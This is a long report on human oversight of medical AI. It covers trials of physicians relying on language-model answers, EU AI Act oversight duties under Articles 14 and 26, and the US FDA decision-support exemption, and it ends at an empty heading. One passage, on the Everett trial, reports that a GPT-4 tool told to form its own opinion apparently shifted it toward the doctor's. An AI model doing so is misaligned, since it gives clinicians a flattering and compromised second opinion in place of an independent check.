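Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found that a language model's answers made physicians more accurate overall but sometimes misled them. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw the model's answers with citations and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The researchers did not plant the model's errors, and in 48 cases it was wrong where the physician had been right. Of these 48 cases, there were 25 in which the physician thought that none of the citations supported the wrong answer, and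 physicians kept their own answer in 23 of them. In the other 23 cases, the physician thought that a citation did support the wrong answer, and physicians kept their own in only eight.

Every physician in this study had answered first, but many still abandoned their answers. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. Questions where a wrong answer looks well supported may simply be harder.

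Training does not remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either sound suggestions or ones with clinically significant errors inserted. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 per cent consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

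Doctors can make the same mistake as an AI without being misled by it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) ran the AI in the background even when doctors could not see it. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors' first diagnosis matched it 38.8 per cent of the time if they could not see the suggestion and 55.8 per cent of the time if they could. Only the difference could be automation bias, and with 13 doctors it was not statistically significant. The same doctors were 12.3 percentage points more likely to include the correct diagnosis among their top three when they had the AI. At least one of the researchers was affiliated with the system's maker.

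A less reliable AI also does not always lower doctors' accuracy much. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, had 22 general practitioners diagnose lung disease with a more and a less reliable AI. Their accuracy was 97.5 per cent with the more reliable AI and 95.5 per cent with the less reliable one. The doctors probably knew most of the answers before they saw the AI's, because they had up to 90 seconds with each patient's file first and only three diagnoses to choose from.

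Two randomised trials found that changing what doctors see can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians ChatGPT's recommendations for six cases, with deliberate errors in three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light and an accuracy score for each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light came from three other language models, so the trial partly tested a second machine check. That check would presumably help less where all the models make the same mistake.

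*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports the other trial, which changed the workflow by using a custom version of GPT-4 that compared its own assessment of a case with the doctor's and listed where they agreed and disagreed. The 70 doctors scored 85 per cent when the AI assessed the case first and 82 per cent when they did, against 75 per cent with conventional resources only. The order made no significant difference to the total score, but doctors who saw the AI's assessment first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

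When doctors went first, the AI appeared to adjust its opinion to theirs, although its instructions were to form it independently. A second opinion is worth less if the first has influenced it, and hospitals could avoid this by withholding the doctor's answer until the AI has given its own. The trial shows that the workflow can improve diagnosis, but not that it helps doctors catch a failing system, because it included no planted errors.

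### Whether a reviewer makes a better AI worse

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in *Nature Medicine*, tabulates three trials that scored doctors alone, doctors with AI and the AI alone. Goh and colleagues ran two of them, and McDuff and colleagues ran the third. The table below adds figures from the Everett and Chanda trials, where the physicians' recorded decisions imply a score for the model.

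| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh (2024), diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh (2025), treatment decisions | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff (2025), correct diagnosis among top ten | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnosis | 75% | 82 to 85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology questions | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

In all five, doctors with AI scored higher than doctors alone and lower than the AI alone, though in Everett's trial the difference from the AI was not significant (its abstract gives the AI's score as 90 per cent). Doctors with AI therefore passed the second Marburg test but not the first. The AIs in these studies are now old. The same comment reports that OpenAI's o1, which is no longer recent either, scored 97 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 per cent for physicians.

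Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* that once an AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, having doctors correct it is likely to make care worse. Their main evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in many fields. According to the summary in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, people working with AI did on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) adds that the pairing helped where people were better than the AI and hurt where the AI was better. It also notes that Neal Khosla, one of four co-authors of the Emanuel essay,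 runs the health company Curai, and that Vinod Khosla, another co-author, has investments in Curai and OpenAI.

Arithmetic explains the pattern. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *d* the share of its errors that the doctor corrects and *f* the share of its correct answers that she changes to wrong ones. Their joint accuracy is *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*, which exceeds *a* only if *d*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). To improve on an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, she must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, she must be more than 99 times as likely.

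The physicians in Chanda's study ended up with the right answer on 31 of the model's 92 errors (34 per cent) and with a wrong answer on 67 of its 644 correct answers (10 per cent). They were about three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. To be more accurate than the model alone, they needed to be more than seven times as likely.

But these rates are not fixed, which weakens the argument. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) reanalysed the studies in Vaccaro's meta-analysis and found that most never told participants whether their decisions had been right. Without this feedback, people cannot learn when to trust the AI. People and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two in studies that gave both feedback and explanations, but tended to do worse than the better of the two in studies that gave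 explanations without feedback. The studies also differed in other ways, so experiments that vary the feedback directly are needed to test its effect. Clinics would also have to supply the feedback, which is hard when the result arrives months later or, as with a missed adenoma, perhaps never.

Another objection is that most of these scores come from written or simulated cases, as Emanuel and colleagues concede. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care in which AI support improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), an account of the same trial, adds that the tool was safe and that the outcomes measured were short-term. The trial does not show that doctors with AI are better than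 AI alone, but it is a reason not to assume that higher scores on test cases mean healthier patients.

John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Axios that performing a diagnostic test is not in itself the practice of medicine (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). That may well be true, but it doesn't address the claim about accuracy.

The comparisons also assume that the AI keeps working. In Marburg, review lowered accuracy by 8.5 percentage points when the AI was reliable and raised it by 58 when the AI failed completely. On those figures, review would raise average accuracy only if the AI failed completely in more than about one case in eight, and no hospital should let it fail that often. If breakdowns are rare, having a doctor review every case to guard against them seems likely to do more harm than good, unless the errors she catches are much more harmful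 than the ones she introduces.

One alternative is to divide the cases between the AI and clinicians. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard. The AI outperformed most of the radiologists, but showing them its output did not improve their performance on average, because they gave it too little weight. Rajpurkar proposes that the AI read the cases on which it is confident and that clinicians read the rest, seeing AI help only when they are unsure. This prevents clinicians from discounting the AI's good answers, but it depends on the AI's confidence being justified, and a malfunctioning system may be confident in wrong answers.

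### Finding a failure across many cases

Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and manufacturers are better placed than a busy doctor to detect a malfunction, because they can watch for shifts across many patients. Cognitive forcing might help with detection even if it doesn't improve the doctor's own decision, since it records what she thought before the AI could influence her.

Suppose doctors are right 80 per cent of the time unaided and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. Their unaided answers would agree with a 90 per cent accurate AI on 74 per cent of cases. If the AI's accuracy fell to 60 per cent, agreement would fall to 56 per cent. A hospital could detect that drop from a few hundred cases, even if none of its doctors had noticed anything, but it would still have to find out whether the AI, the doctors or the patients had changed.

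Schlicker and colleagues also suggest that forming an independent judgement may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, though they did not test this. However, in Everett's trial, doctors who answered first spent an average of 57 seconds longer on each case, though this difference could be due to chance. The difference rose to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded doctors who had not followed the procedure.

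## Human oversight duties in European Union law

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and puts duties on both the maker of a medical AI system (the "provider") and the hospital that uses it (the "deployer"). The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer must choose suitable people to oversee it. Neither duty applies to medical devices yet, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed both until 2 August 2028. A separate reform of device law may remove or rewrite them before then.

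### How a medical device becomes high-risk

The oversight duties cover only high-risk AI systems. For medical products, this status depends on two older laws, the medical device regulation and its counterpart for in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples such as blood. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the AI must be a product covered by one of those regulations, or a safety component of such a product, and the regulation must require an independent organisation, known as a notified body, to assess the product before it goes on sale.

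The medical device regulation sorts products into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of rising risk. Makers can certify most class I products themselves, but a notified body must certify anything higher. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment normally falls into class IIa or above, so a program that analyses scans is normally high-risk. Taylor Wessing thinks the same is true of the vast majority of AI-enabled devices.

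Because the AI Act relies on these classes, a change in device law can remove the oversight duties for a product without amending the Act. The Commission's pending reform would relax the classification rules for certain devices, as Trevino notes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* (2026). Any AI product that moved down to self-certified class I would no longer be high-risk on this ground.

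The 2026 amendment also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or user assistance no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health. This could exempt minor features inside a larger machine, such as one that organises a scanner's work list. The change does not affect diagnostic software sold on its own, because that software is itself the product.

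### The five abilities in Article 14

The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, first sets a general requirement that high-risk systems be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee them in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The maker can build the measures into the product or specify them for the hospital to carry out. The article then lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

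The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. This is probably the most demanding of the oversight requirements. A maker can describe known weaknesses in a manual, but a doctor can notice a new fault only if she has something to compare the output with. In the Marburg experiment, the researchers told participants how accurate the AI had been in validation, and most still did not notice when it failed.

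Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Because the duty is to enable awareness of the bias, not to prevent it, a maker might argue that an on-screen warning is enough. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. They also argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Hospitals largely control the context, and a radiologist with 80 scans to read before lunch may know about automation bias but not have time to resist it.

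The next ability is to interpret the output correctly, using any available interpretation tools. If the software gives a shadow on a scan a score of 0.7, the radiologist needs to know whether that means a 70 per cent chance of cancer or something else. Such aids can also mislead, as the citations did in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues.

Under Article 14, a doctor must be able to decide not to use the system in a given case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. These options are easy to build and inspect, but the article contains no standard for whether doctors override the output in the right cases.

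Finally, overseers must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state". The meaning is fairly clear for a machine with moving parts. But when a hospital switches off software that marks scans, its radiologists go back to reading the scans alone, which is safe only if they can still do it well. The article does not require anyone to preserve that skill.

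The maker must design the system so that people can exercise all five abilities, but the system can comply even if its users never catch an error. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily handle a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can measure how long a battery lasts, but users' awareness and understanding vary with their training and workload. The paper also lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries whose rules already call for a human role in AI decisions, though in vaguer terms.

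### What the hospital must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers, such as hospitals. A hospital must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority matters because a junior doctor who needs a consultant's permission to reject the software's finding cannot overrule it alone. Support presumably includes time, but the article leaves the hospital free to organise its own resources when it carries out the maker's oversight measures, so it sets no minimum time per case or maximum workload.

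It also does not specify how much competence is necessary or how a hospital should establish it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that organisations asked for evidence that they meet this duty tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart shows who is responsible, which is useful after an accident, but not whether that person can find a mistake.

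The hospital must also use the system according to its instructions and monitor how it operates. If the hospital has reason to think even proper use may endanger people, it must suspend the system and tell the maker and the authorities. It must report serious incidents immediately. If the hospital controls the system's automatic logs, it must keep them for at least six months. It must also tell staff and their representatives before it introduces such a system at work. These duties could protect patients, but the duties to suspend and report apply only once someone notices a problem.

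Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied to every provider and deployer since February 2025, whether or not their AI is high-risk, so it covers a hospital whose doctors use a general-purpose chatbot. It originally required them to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The July amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), now requires only measures "to support the development of AI literacy". It explicitly does not require providers or deployers to guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual.

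According to the amendment's preamble, the stricter duty did not suit all organisations and burdened smaller ones. The law firm DLA Piper reported that the Commission's first draft would have transformed the duty, while Parliament insisted on an explicit obligation for providers and deployers. MedTech Europe (2026), the trade association for device makers, describes the outcome as a broadening of the duty. For a hospital, it looks more like a relaxation, since the old text at least named a result to aim for.

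Even the stricter version would have done little to preserve clinicians' skill at working without AI, because AI literacy is knowledge about AI. A radiologist could still explain how her software works and where it tends to fail after losing the ability to spot a small tumour without it.

### One radiology tool under the Act

A hospital might buy software that marks suspected lung nodules on CT scans. Most of these small growths are harmless, but some are early cancers. In this example, the product first goes on sale in late 2028, when the duties apply in full.

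The maker must build a display that lets radiologists understand the marks and dismiss them. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects compliance to rest mainly on the interface and the instructions for use. According to the firm's paper *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices*, the instructions must help users understand the system's capacities and limits and interpret its output. For this product, they might explain that it often misses nodules next to blood vessels. The maker must also demonstrate compliance in technical documentation, which a notified body reviews as part of the ordinary device assessment, and must monitor the product's performance after the sale.

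The hospital must name the radiologists who will oversee the software, make sure they are trained and have the authority to reject its findings, and follow the maker's instructions. It must also monitor the software's performance and keep the logs for at least six months, which is a short time for detecting missed cancers. If both the software and the radiologist miss a nodule in January, the cancer may not come to light until the following year, by which time the hospital could lawfully have deleted the record of what the software marked.

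The Act requires the maker to declare the software's accuracy, but it does not require anyone to measure how accurate a radiologist is when she uses it. Neither the maker nor the hospital has to count how many nodules she finds that the software missed, or how many of its correct marks she dismisses. They do not have to check whether she and the software together do better than either would alone. The Act also does not require anyone to test how well she reads scans without the software, either when it is introduced or three years later.

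Some of the Act's language might support such tests. A notified body could reason that a maker has not demonstrated "effective" oversight until radiologists have read scans on which the software makes known mistakes. An authority could argue that a radiologist who can no longer find nodules lacks the "necessary competence" to oversee software that looks for them. The maker's instructions could also call for regular reading with the software off, and a hospital would then have to follow them. But nothing obliges a notified body, an authority or a maker to do any of this, and a maker has little commercial reason to tell customers to switch its product off.

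Technical standards could make the duty more definite. The Commission asks European standards organisations to write them, and a maker that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. A standard on oversight could require a user study and set the number of planted errors and the minimum share that users must catch. Makers would then have a strong incentive to run the study. These standards are late, which is one of the reasons given in the amendment for postponing the duties. The Commission must also issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 14 and 26, and these too could define competence.

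### The two-person check for biometric identification

The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. Under Article 14, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to police, border, migration or asylum work where it is disproportionate under Union or national law.

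This rule specifies an action, the number of people who must perform it and what happens if they don't. An inspector could check from the records whether two people had confirmed each match, but couldn't check in the same way whether a radiologist had remained aware of automation bias.

The check still does not guarantee good oversight. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 30 of every 100 false matches. If their mistakes were unrelated, only nine of the 100 would get past both. But if both reviewers tend to trust the software when its result looks certain, their mistakes will overlap, and the number could be close to 30. Separate verification stops one reviewer from copying the other, but both can still defer to the software. The Act does not require anyone to measure this deference here either.

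Copying the rule directly into medicine would have drawbacks. The rule makes it harder to act on the software's output, which suits a setting where the main danger is stopping the wrong person and a short wait usually does little harm. But a patient with a suspected bleed in the brain may not be able to wait for a second doctor. The rule also applies only to the software's matches. An equivalent for the lung software would have two radiologists confirm each mark, which would not make either of them more likely to find a nodule the software had left unmarked. To catch such nodules, a second radiologist would have to read the whole scan, which costs far more.

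### How medical devices stayed under the Act

An annex to the Act lists the product laws to which it applies and divides them into two sections. Products covered by the laws in Section A, which include both medical device regulations, must meet the high-risk requirements directly. Only a few of the Act's provisions, excluding Articles 14 and 26, apply to products covered by the laws in Section B. Most of the debate in 2026 was about whether to move medical devices from Section A to Section B.

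The European Commission made conflicting proposals about medical devices within a month. On 19 November 2025 it proposed the amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would have delayed the duties but left devices in Section A. On 16 December it published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a reform of the device regulations that would also have changed the annex. According to Hogan Lovells, the reform would have largely removed AI-based devices from the Act.

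Parliament favoured removal without waiting for the reform, and Medical Device Network reports that a large majority backed this position on 26 March 2026. According to IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*, Parliament's text would have emptied Section A and made each sector's own law the main route to compliance. Shortly before the vote, Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the meaningful obligations that go with it.

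Industry, like Parliament, wanted a single set of rules within device law. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) describes how the association and two other trade bodies lobbied national governments and the Commission's president for this outcome. The Council, which represents the national governments, wanted to keep both sets of rules.

Negotiators failed to agree on 28 April but reached a deal early on 7 May, largely on the Council's terms. The deal moved machinery to Section B, an exemption that MedTech Europe attributes to sustained pressure from Germany. According to Linklaters' *Omnibus Agreement*, negotiators considered the same exemption for medical devices and toys but left it out.

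The final text follows that deal. Parliament adopted it on 16 June. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) expressly replaces the March amendments. The Council approved the text on 29 June, the Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. For AI in medical devices, the high-risk duties now begin on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when standards were ready, but the legislators chose a fixed date.

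Many products will be exempt from the duties for longer than that. A system on the market before August 2028 is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the exemption covers every copy of that model, including those sold later. If the maker of the lung software sold one copy in July 2028, it could keep selling the same version for years without meeting Article 14. The hospitals that bought it would also be exempt from Article 26, because the exemption applies to everyone who operates the system. Software tends to change more often than other devices, so some products will lose the exemption quickly, though makers now have a reason to avoid large redesigns. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The provision does not make clear whether a publicly owned hospital counts as a public authority.

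### Whether the Act duplicates device law

MedTech Europe argues that the device regulations already set rigorous requirements for safety and performance. It says a second layer of rules adds complexity and paperwork without improving standards, and may delay patients' access to new technology. This complaint is reasonable for some of the Act. Both laws require risk management, a quality system and a technical file, so a small company could spend a good deal of money describing the same precautions twice.

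According to the amendment's preamble, the Act complements device law without duplicating it because it covers risks specific to AI, such as biased or unpredictable models, poor accuracy and a lack of transparency. The preamble also states that makers may integrate the Act's requirements into their existing risk and quality systems. The Commission must publish guidelines on how to do this by 1 August 2027. The preamble's list of risks does not include over-reliance by users or the loss of their skills.

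The duplication argument is weak on oversight. Hogan Lovells states that the medical device regulation contains no human oversight requirement. The regulation does make manufacturers reduce the risk of errors in use and consider the training of the device's users, which overlaps with the Act's requirement that overseers be able to interpret an output. But it is debatable whether a doctor who accepts a wrong answer from a properly working display has made an error in use. The device regulation also mainly addresses those who make and sell products, so it has no real counterpart to the hospital's duty under the Act to assign competent overseers.

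Medicine might lose the duties in Article 26 if medical devices were treated the same way as machinery. The Commission must write the Act's design requirements, including Article 14, into the machinery rules by August 2028, but Article 26 is not on the list of provisions to carry over. The Commission's December proposal for medical devices was looser still. According to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, it would have required the Commission only to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when adopting further rules under the device regulation.

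The amendment includes a compromise for overlaps between the Act and device law. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law already gives equal or better protection, and it may then limit the matching parts of the Act. It may limit Article 14 but not Article 26. The Commission would struggle to justify limiting Article 14 while device law has no oversight requirement, but it would be easier if the reform added even a short clause on oversight to the device regulations.

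### The pending reform of the device regulations

The dispute has continued since the May agreement because the December proposal is still before Parliament and the Council. MedTech Europe called the reform "the critical vehicle" for the concerns the amendment had left unresolved. Experts at a conference in Barcelona in November 2026 were still asking for a simpler framework for AI in healthcare products, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*.

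Parliament's public health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. Its version keeps most of the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The same day, TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent assessments could create new risks for patients. The Council adopted its position on 8 December. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* (2026) welcomes parts of that position but again criticises weaker safety requirements for AI. Some of the association's members earn fees from assessing devices, so its interest in independent assessment is partly commercial.

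Parliament and the Council must still agree on a common text. If that text moves medical devices to Section B and takes effect before August 2028, Articles 14 and 26 will never have applied to those devices.

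## The US exemption for software a clinician can check

In the United States, clinical decision support software can be exempt from medical device law if a clinician can check it. The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in December 2016. Software that qualifies is not a medical device, so its maker does not need FDA authorisation before selling it and has no duty under device law to report harms afterwards.

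### The four criteria

The U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use* contains four criteria, and software must meet them all:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
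3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It enables the professional "to independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that its maker does not intend her to rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient.

Software that marks polyps during a colonoscopy or nodules on a CT scan fails the first criterion because it analyses images, so it is a device even if a doctor can easily check its marks. The exemption matters most for programs that use the text and numbers in a patient's record. These could include some language models.

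FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that does not bind makers, explains how the agency reads the criteria. According to *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the text by the consultancy Innolitics, a maker can satisfy the fourth criterion by telling the professional what the software is for, what information it needs, how its maker developed and tested it, and which facts about the patient support the recommendation or are missing. A maker may use another method if it still allows independent review. The guidance adds that some developers "may need to perform usability testing", but it sets no pass mark.

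The exemption does not require anyone to carry out the review. Its criteria concern what the maker intends the software to do, and the fourth requires only that a professional be able to examine the reasons for a recommendation. If a busy doctor accepts every recommendation without opening the explanation, she may be negligent under state law, but the software remains exempt as long as its maker genuinely designed and sold it for independent review. Her hospital does not have to give her time to read the explanation, and the maker does not have to find out whether she does. The European AI Act would at least require a hospital to assign a competent person to oversee a high-risk system.

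The exemption makes sense for software that works like a reference book. Doctors have long consulted textbooks that no regulator approved, and they can judge a guideline's advice for themselves. The exemption is harder to justify if showing the basis for a recommendation makes people trust it too much. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians often gave up a correct answer when they thought a citation supported the model's wrong one.

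Congress allowed the FDA to bring exempt decision support back under regulation. The agency must find that using the software would be "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences", publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment. One of the factors it must consider is whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of a recommendation. But the agency first has to learn of the danger, which is harder when the maker has no duty to report harms.

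### Two treatment lists

The fourth criterion can decide whether a program is a device, as two examples in the guidance show. Both programs take a patient's diagnosis and demographic details from the medical record, analyse outcomes in a database of clinical studies and give the doctor a ranked list of treatments. The program that ranks chemotherapy drugs is exempt, but the one that ranks treatments for depression is a device.

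| Criterion | Chemotherapy list | Depression list |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis of images or signals | Met | Met |
| Uses medical information | Met | Met |
| Gives recommendations to a professional | Met | Met |
| Professional can review the basis | Met: supplies the full study reports, the studies closest to this patient and the drugs' warnings | Not met: leaves out the full reports, the closest studies and the warnings |
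| Result | Exempt | Device |

If the top-ranked antidepressant did well only in studies of much younger patients, a psychiatrist could learn this from the reports and choose another drug. Without the reports, she would have to trust the ranking or ignore it.

But the maker of the depression list could probably avoid regulation by adding the missing documents, without improving the ranking or showing that it helps patients. In both examples, the guidance assumes that the doctor will have enough time and training to assess the studies, but nobody has to check whether this is true in the clinics that buy the software.

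Urgency alone can also disqualify software from the exemption. Software that analyses a patient's record and raises an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a device even if it displays its reasons clearly. The FDA considers a professional facing an urgent decision unlikely to have time to review them.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance. It issued another version on 29 January with only a minor correction that deleted a reference to time-critical decisions, to match the earlier changes.

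The most important change concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options, which the 2022 guidance treated as a device. The FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. For example, a program may recommend a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. A diagnostic program may offer a single diagnosis when the alternatives are very unlikely.

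Under this policy, the FDA chooses not to enforce the law against such software, which still fails the third criterion. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, goes further than the guidance by stating that software giving a single recommendation can be "non-device". The distinction makes little difference to a developer today, but *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the FDA can withdraw this policy if it sees a need.

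The law firm Covington argues that the old rule was hard to apply because it seemed to require a list even when only one option was appropriate. That is a fair complaint, since padding a list with poor options would not help a doctor think. But the FDA has not explained how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate. The doctor is often supposed to make that judgement, and the software now makes it before she sees the screen.

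The FDA also became more tolerant of risk scores. In its 2022 guidance, it treated any score for a specific disease as too specific to be a mere recommendation. The new version deletes that statement, and the FDA now tolerates, for example, a program that predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA will regulate the same program if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the agency has not specified where it draws the line between these two cases.

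Makers can also disclose less detail. They may summarise their methods at a level that suits their audience, and should put the most relevant information first to avoid overloading the user. Doctors might be more likely to read a shorter explanation, but it could omit detail that would reveal a mistake.

The FDA kept its restriction on time-critical software but now bases it mainly on the fourth criterion, where the guidance also discusses automation bias. According to the guidance, urgency makes this bias worse because the user cannot adequately consider other information. Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time and that the FDA's only citation is an aerospace paper from 2004. Later experiments with heart sounds and mammograms give better reason to worry about automation bias than this thin citation does, though neither experiment compared urgent decisions with unhurried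 ones.

### Deregulation or clarification

Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, presented the January changes as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the changes reflect a push towards deregulation, and wonder whether the agency has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety. They also find it unusual that the FDA did not seek public comment first. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* also calls the changes a significant relaxation. It adds that they have not met the kind of backlash that followed the 2022 guidance, which Senator Bill Cassidy thought departed from the Cures Act.

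Covington sees no fundamental shift toward deregulation, because the FDA kept its interpretation of the statute and most of its existing policies. Cooley calls the updates incremental but describes the change on single recommendations as a significant departure.

The two readings differ mainly because one is based on the legal test and the other on its practical effect. The test has hardly changed, so lawyers comparing the FDA's interpretations can reasonably call the update modest. But a company whose antibiotic program gives a single answer can now sell it without the review that the 2022 guidance called for. For the doctor who uses that program, this is deregulation, and it makes her own check of its answer more important.

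The guidance also does not make clear how it applies to language models. It mentions AI only in a list of methods that a maker might summarise, and Covington notes that it does not address chatbots for clinicians. One of its examples suggests that it may be hard for such products to qualify for the exemption. In that example, a program that learned from 100,000 cases to recommend follow-up after a mammogram is a device, partly because the doctor cannot see which variables most influenced its advice. A language model can produce reasons on request, but those reasons may not describe how it reached its answer.

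### A retinal test that no clinician reads

The FDA has also authorised devices whose output no clinician checks against the original data. IDx-DR, authorised on 11 April 2018, was the first to make a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. A worker in a primary care clinic photographs the patient's eyes and the software analyses the pictures. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, the result is either a referral to an eye specialist or advice to return for screening in 12 months. The doctor who receives the result and advises the patient does not need to know how to interpret retinal images.

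Innolitics' *IDx-DR* describes the main evidence used in place of that reading, a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The device's operators had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training, so the trial tested the whole procedure with the kind of staff who would use it. Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same patients, and three expert readers graded those images without seeing the software's results.

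The software had to reach thresholds fixed in advance, 85 per cent for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the test detects) and 82.5 per cent for specificity (the share of people without it whom the test clears). Among the 819 patients with usable results, it detected 173 of 198 cases, a sensitivity of 87.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 81.9 to 92.9). Its specificity was 89.5 per cent. Both figures exceeded the thresholds, though the confidence interval means the true sensitivity could be a little below 85 per cent.

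The software missed the other 25 cases, which were among the about 580 people it cleared. An eye specialist examines the patients it refers, so a false alarm should soon be caught. But nobody routinely re-examines the patients it clears, so a missed case may go undetected for a year, until the next screening.

The FDA limited that risk by authorising the device only for a narrow task. It is for adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy, it works with one model of camera, and its label warns that it does not detect other eye diseases such as glaucoma. If the pictures are too poor to analyse, staff must retest or refer the patient. The FDA also set conditions for all devices of this type, including a training programme and a test of how that training affects users' performance. Innolitics' *K221183* shows the same type of authorisation for an Aeye Health system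 in November 2022, with a study of novice operators.

These conditions show that the FDA can require a manufacturer to test people together with its product. In this case, the people had to learn to take a good photograph, a skill that is much easier to establish than the ability to catch a diagnostic error.

Few AI devices have comparable evidence, even though most leave the final decision to a clinician. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, reports that only 34 of 1,357 authorised AI devices had links to registered prospective trials. Researchers had evaluated only three against outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or hospital readmission. The IDx-DR trial measured how accurately the software found disease, not whether patients kept their sight.

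### Autonomous devices and language models in 2026

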